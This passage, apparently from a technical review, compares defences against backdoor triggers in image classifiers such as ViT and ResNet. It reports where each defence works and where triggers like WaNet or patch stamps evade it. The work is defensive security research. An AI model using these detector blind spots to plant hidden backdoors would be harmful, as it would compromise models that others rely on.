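With BadNets, ViT's ASR fell from 98.47% to 10.01% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.02% to 0.51% on TinyImageNet. Both final values are close to the target class's share of the test images, so the retrained ViT shows no sign of the backdoor. Its clean accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of the original on all three datasets.

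Filtering also removed most of the backdoor from the convolutional networks, but it lowered their clean accuracy more. ResNet-18's fell from 96.8% to 92.3% on CIFAR-10, and BiT's fell from 81.0% to 72.3% on TinyImageNet. Doan and colleagues attribute these losses to the clean images that the test removed by mistake. They report this experiment only for a patch trigger.

### Covering the region that matters most

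Subramanya and colleagues use an interpretation map to guess where the trigger is. The defence has four steps:

1. Compute the map for the class that the model predicts.
2. Add up the map's values within a sliding window.
3. Cover the window with the highest total.
4. Classify the altered image.

They tested it on ImageNet images carrying HTBA's 30-by-30-pixel stamp.

| Network | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
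|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| CaiT | 81.6% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 74.2% |
| PatchConv | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| VGG16 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |

Covering the highlighted region removed nearly three quarters of the successful attacks on ViT-Base and lowered clean accuracy by 2 points. On the three purely convolutional networks, clean accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points and the covering did little or nothing to stop the attack. PatchConv, which has a single attention step, gave results similar to the transformers'. The defence may therefore need only an attention layer that produces a good map, not a full transformer.

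A BadNets stamp appears in the training data, so it should be no harder to find than HTBA's, but Subramanya and colleagues give no figure for BadNets.

A defender also has to guess the stamp's size. The researchers covered squares from 10 by 10 to 70 by 70 pixels, and the ASR was lowest when the square was the same size as the stamp. Every other size also lowered the ASR, with little effect on clean accuracy in the class under attack, so a rough guess may be good enough.

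The defence worked better when training had prepared the model for missing regions. One version of the training blacked out the most important 30-by-30 region of each image. Another dropped the corresponding tokens, which a transformer can handle because it accepts sequences of different lengths. Dropping tokens lowered ViT-Base's attack success rate to 42.0% before any defence at test time, and to 8.0% after covering. Accuracy on clean images of the attacked class was 82.7% with the defence, compared with 77.4% for the original model without it.

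The same defence barely affected WaNet. Covering the highlighted region lowered its ASR on ViT-Base from 41.8% to 36.0%, while covering a random region lowered it to 39.6%. A 30-by-30 square hides less than 2% of a 224-by-224 image, leaving most of the warp in place. Blend and SIG also cover the whole image, so they should be similarly hard to block, but Subramanya and colleagues did not test them.

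Other defences look for unusual attention directly. *DetectViT* used measurements of attention heads to detect optimised stamps and an optimised overlay, but did not test a warp. Attacks designed to evade attention-based detectors already exist.

### Mixing the input with other images

STRIP, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2019, blends an incoming image with many clean ones and checks how much the predictions vary. Blending obscures the content of an ordinary image, so the predictions become uncertain, but a strong trigger still makes the model favour the target class. The defender therefore looks for unusually low entropy, meaning the model puts most of its probability on a few classes.

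Subramanya and colleagues tested STRIP against BadNets and HTBA on ImageNet, mixing each image with 100 clean ones. They found that the average entropies of clean and triggered images differed too little for a reliable test. ResNet and ResMLP were among the clearest failures. They concluded that STRIP is poorly suited to large networks and to datasets as varied as ImageNet.

This result may be partly due to weak backdoors. The researchers averaged over all images of the source class, but the BadNets stamp changed the prediction for at most 70% of those images, depending on the network. The remaining images behave much like clean ones and bring the two averages closer together. A backdoor with an ASR near 100% would be a fairer test of STRIP.

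An even mixture also halves the strength of a distributed trigger, such as a Blend overlay or a SIG wave. In the face-recognition experiments by Chen and colleagues, halving the Hello Kitty overlay at test time roughly halved the ASR when the attacker had poisoned few images. A trigger weakened this much would no longer keep the prediction constant, so STRIP would have little to detect.

### Scanning the weights

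The weight edit that removed most backdoors requires knowing the trigger, so it is not a practical defence. Karayalçin and colleagues also propose a scan that needs neither the trigger nor any images.

The scan compares the model's last layer with its early ones. The last layer holds a vector cᵢ for each class i, and the score for that class rises as the final [CLS] vector moves in the direction of cᵢ. If W is the output matrix of an attention or MLP layer, the product cᵢᵀW shows how strongly each input to that matrix pushes the residual stream towards class i. No single class should stand out much in the early layers unless a backdoor has created a shortcut to it.

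For each class, the defender goes through the first n layers and counts the entries of cᵢᵀW whose absolute value exceeds a threshold t. This count is the class's score, sᵢ. The scan then measures how far the top score stands out:

Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(σ, t)

σ is the standard deviation of all the scores except the top one. If Z is above 3, the model probably has a backdoor, and the top class is the likely target. For example, if the top class has 12 large entries, the next class has 2, and σ is 1, then Z is 10 and the scan flags the model. If the top class has only 4 large entries, Z is 2 and the scan does not flag it.

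WaNet was easy to detect on ViT-B/16, where the correct target class stood out clearly for many combinations of n and t. The same was true of BPP, which reduces the number of colour levels, while SSBA was often borderline. The scan failed completely on TrojanNN, and the researchers say the same of patch triggers in general. The results were roughly consistent across poisoning rates and across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

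This fits the order in which the triggers reach the [CLS] token. With WaNet, early layers may already produce a signal close to the target class, while a stamp's signal probably arrives after the layers the scan examines. The scan might miss Blend for the same reason, but the paper's discussion does not assess it separately.

The scan takes about a minute per model, so it is practical as a first check. Its reliability is less clear, because Karayalçin and colleagues searched over many values of n and t while already knowing the target class. A real defender has to choose n and t in advance. They also report no false-alarm rate for models without a backdoor, which makes a high score hard to interpret.

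They acknowledge that an attacker who controls training could bypass the scan fairly easily. They consider such control a strong assumption, but the original WaNet attack makes it.

### Using adversarial perturbations to find the target

Two further defences use the adversarial perturbations described in the last section. Their developers tested them on convolutional networks, and the PGD experiments by Karayalçin and colleagues show how far the ideas behind them hold on ViT-B/16.

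Niu and colleagues (2024) observed that perturbing clean images tends to push a backdoored model's predictions towards its target class. A defender can therefore perturb many images and suspect the class the model predicts most often. On CIFAR-10, at a 10% poisoning rate, the ViT assigned 628 of 3,200 perturbed images to the target class with BadNets, 623 with Blend and 1,203 with WaNet. An even split among the ten classes would give 320.

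The signal was unreliable on CIFAR-100. With BadNets and WaNet, some other classes received about as many images as the target class, and with Blend the target class received almost none. A defender who suspected the most common class would often be wrong. The method seems usable only when there are few classes, and even on CIFAR-10 the count for WaNet fell to 366 when the attacker poisoned 1% of the training set.

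Yin and colleagues (2025) examine incoming images instead. They found that PGD needs more steps to change the prediction for a triggered image than for a clean one, so a high number of steps suggests a trigger. PGD tends to reverse the trigger direction on ViTs, which would explain the extra steps. This is encouraging for the defence, but Karayalçin and colleagues did not measure how many triggered images it would catch.

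### What carries over from convolutional networks

Most general defences come from research on convolutional networks, and so does the original evidence that WaNet evades them. Nguyen and Tran say that no existing defence could detect or weaken WaNet. The defences they discuss include STRIP and fine-pruning, which removes units that stay inactive on clean images, on the theory that these units may serve the backdoor.

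The WaNet paper says the attack succeeds because earlier defences all assume a stamped trigger. This explains well why WaNet, with the help of noise mode, evades methods that search for a stamp, such as Neural Cleanse. It fits fine-pruning less well, because fine-pruning looks at how active each unit is, whatever shape the trigger has. Fine-pruning would fail against any backdoor that relies on the same units as normal classification.

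*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) instead searches the training data. For each class, the defender compares the network's internal vectors for its training images and removes the images whose vectors lie furthest out along the direction of greatest variation. Nguyen and Tran left such defences out, but spectral signatures could help against an attacker who only supplies poisoned images, as in the usual BadNets, Blend and SIG experiments.

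*BackdoorBench* is the main source for the claim that general defences do much worse on vision transformers. Karayalçin and colleagues cite its results, including its CIFAR-100 leaderboard, but do not report the decline for each trigger. A defence could look weak on average because it fails on every trigger or because it fails badly on one or two.

Defences designed for convolutional networks will probably work somewhat less well on transformers. Several methods that inspect weights measure the sensitivity of individual channels in convolutional layers, and this measure does not transfer directly to a transformer. Other methods look for a small set of units responsible for the backdoor. In a transformer's residual stream, a feature can lie along a direction that combines many units, so removing individual units may leave it largely intact.

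Li's interleaved ensemble unlearning (2024) is meant to keep backdoors out of a vision transformer during fine-tuning. Karayalçin and colleagues mention it as an unlearning defence for ViTs but do not compare it with their own method.

A newer defence learns to recognise backdoored models from examples. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, represent a trained network as a graph, with its channels as nodes and its weights as edges. They train a second network, the *metanetwork*, to classify these graphs. To handle large models, the metanetwork merges each layer's nodes into one after an initial round of processing.

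They trained 200 ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with each of BadNets, Blend and WaNet, and tested how well the metanetwork could tell them from clean models. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Detector | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hierarchical metanetwork | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
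| Summary statistics of each layer | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Metanetwork without merged layers | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |

The best metanetwork detected backdoors almost perfectly, but simple statistics came close. All three attacks must therefore change the weights of these models in ways that are easy to detect. Each detector was trained on examples of the same attack, architecture and dataset used to test it, so the results do not show that it could recognise an unfamiliar trigger. A defender would also have to train hundreds of backdoored models before using this method.

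Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested their backdoor detection method only on ResNet-18, so they did not show that it works on transformers. They did process vision transformers with up to 86 million parameters, but only to predict properties such as accuracy and robustness to corrupted images. The method could be applied to ViTs if someone trained a large enough collection of backdoored ones.

### Results by defence and trigger

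In the table below, "no result" means the named study gives no figure or verdict for that trigger, though other researchers may have tested the combination. The last two rows are for convolutional networks, so they are poor evidence about transformers.

| Defence | Network | BadNets | Blend | SIG | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping and shuffling squares, Doan and colleagues | ViT | Caught 90% to 96% of images, with many false alarms on TinyImageNet | No result | No result | No result |
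| Covering the highlighted region, Subramanya and colleagues | ViT-Base | No result; with HTBA's stamp, ASR fell from 61.4% to 16.4% | No result | No result | ASR fell from 41.8% to 36.0% |
| STRIP, Subramanya and colleagues | Several ImageNet networks | Poor signal | No result | No result | No result |
| Attention heads, *DetectViT* | Vision transformers | No result for a plain stamp; picked out optimised ones | No result for a plain overlay; picked out an optimised one | No result | No result |
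| Weight scan, Karayalçin and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Missed, like other patch triggers | No separate verdict | No result | Detected easily |
| Most common class after PGD, Karayalçin and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Some signal on CIFAR-10, unreliable on CIFAR-100 | Some signal on CIFAR-10, none on CIFAR-100 | No result | Strong signal on CIFAR-10 at higher poisoning rates, unreliable on CIFAR-100 |
| Existing defences in 2021, Nguyen and Tran | Convolutional networks | No result | No result | No result | Evaded, by the attackers' own account |
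| Metanetwork, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues | ResNet-18 | AUROC 1.000 | AUROC 0.999 | No result | AUROC 1.000 |
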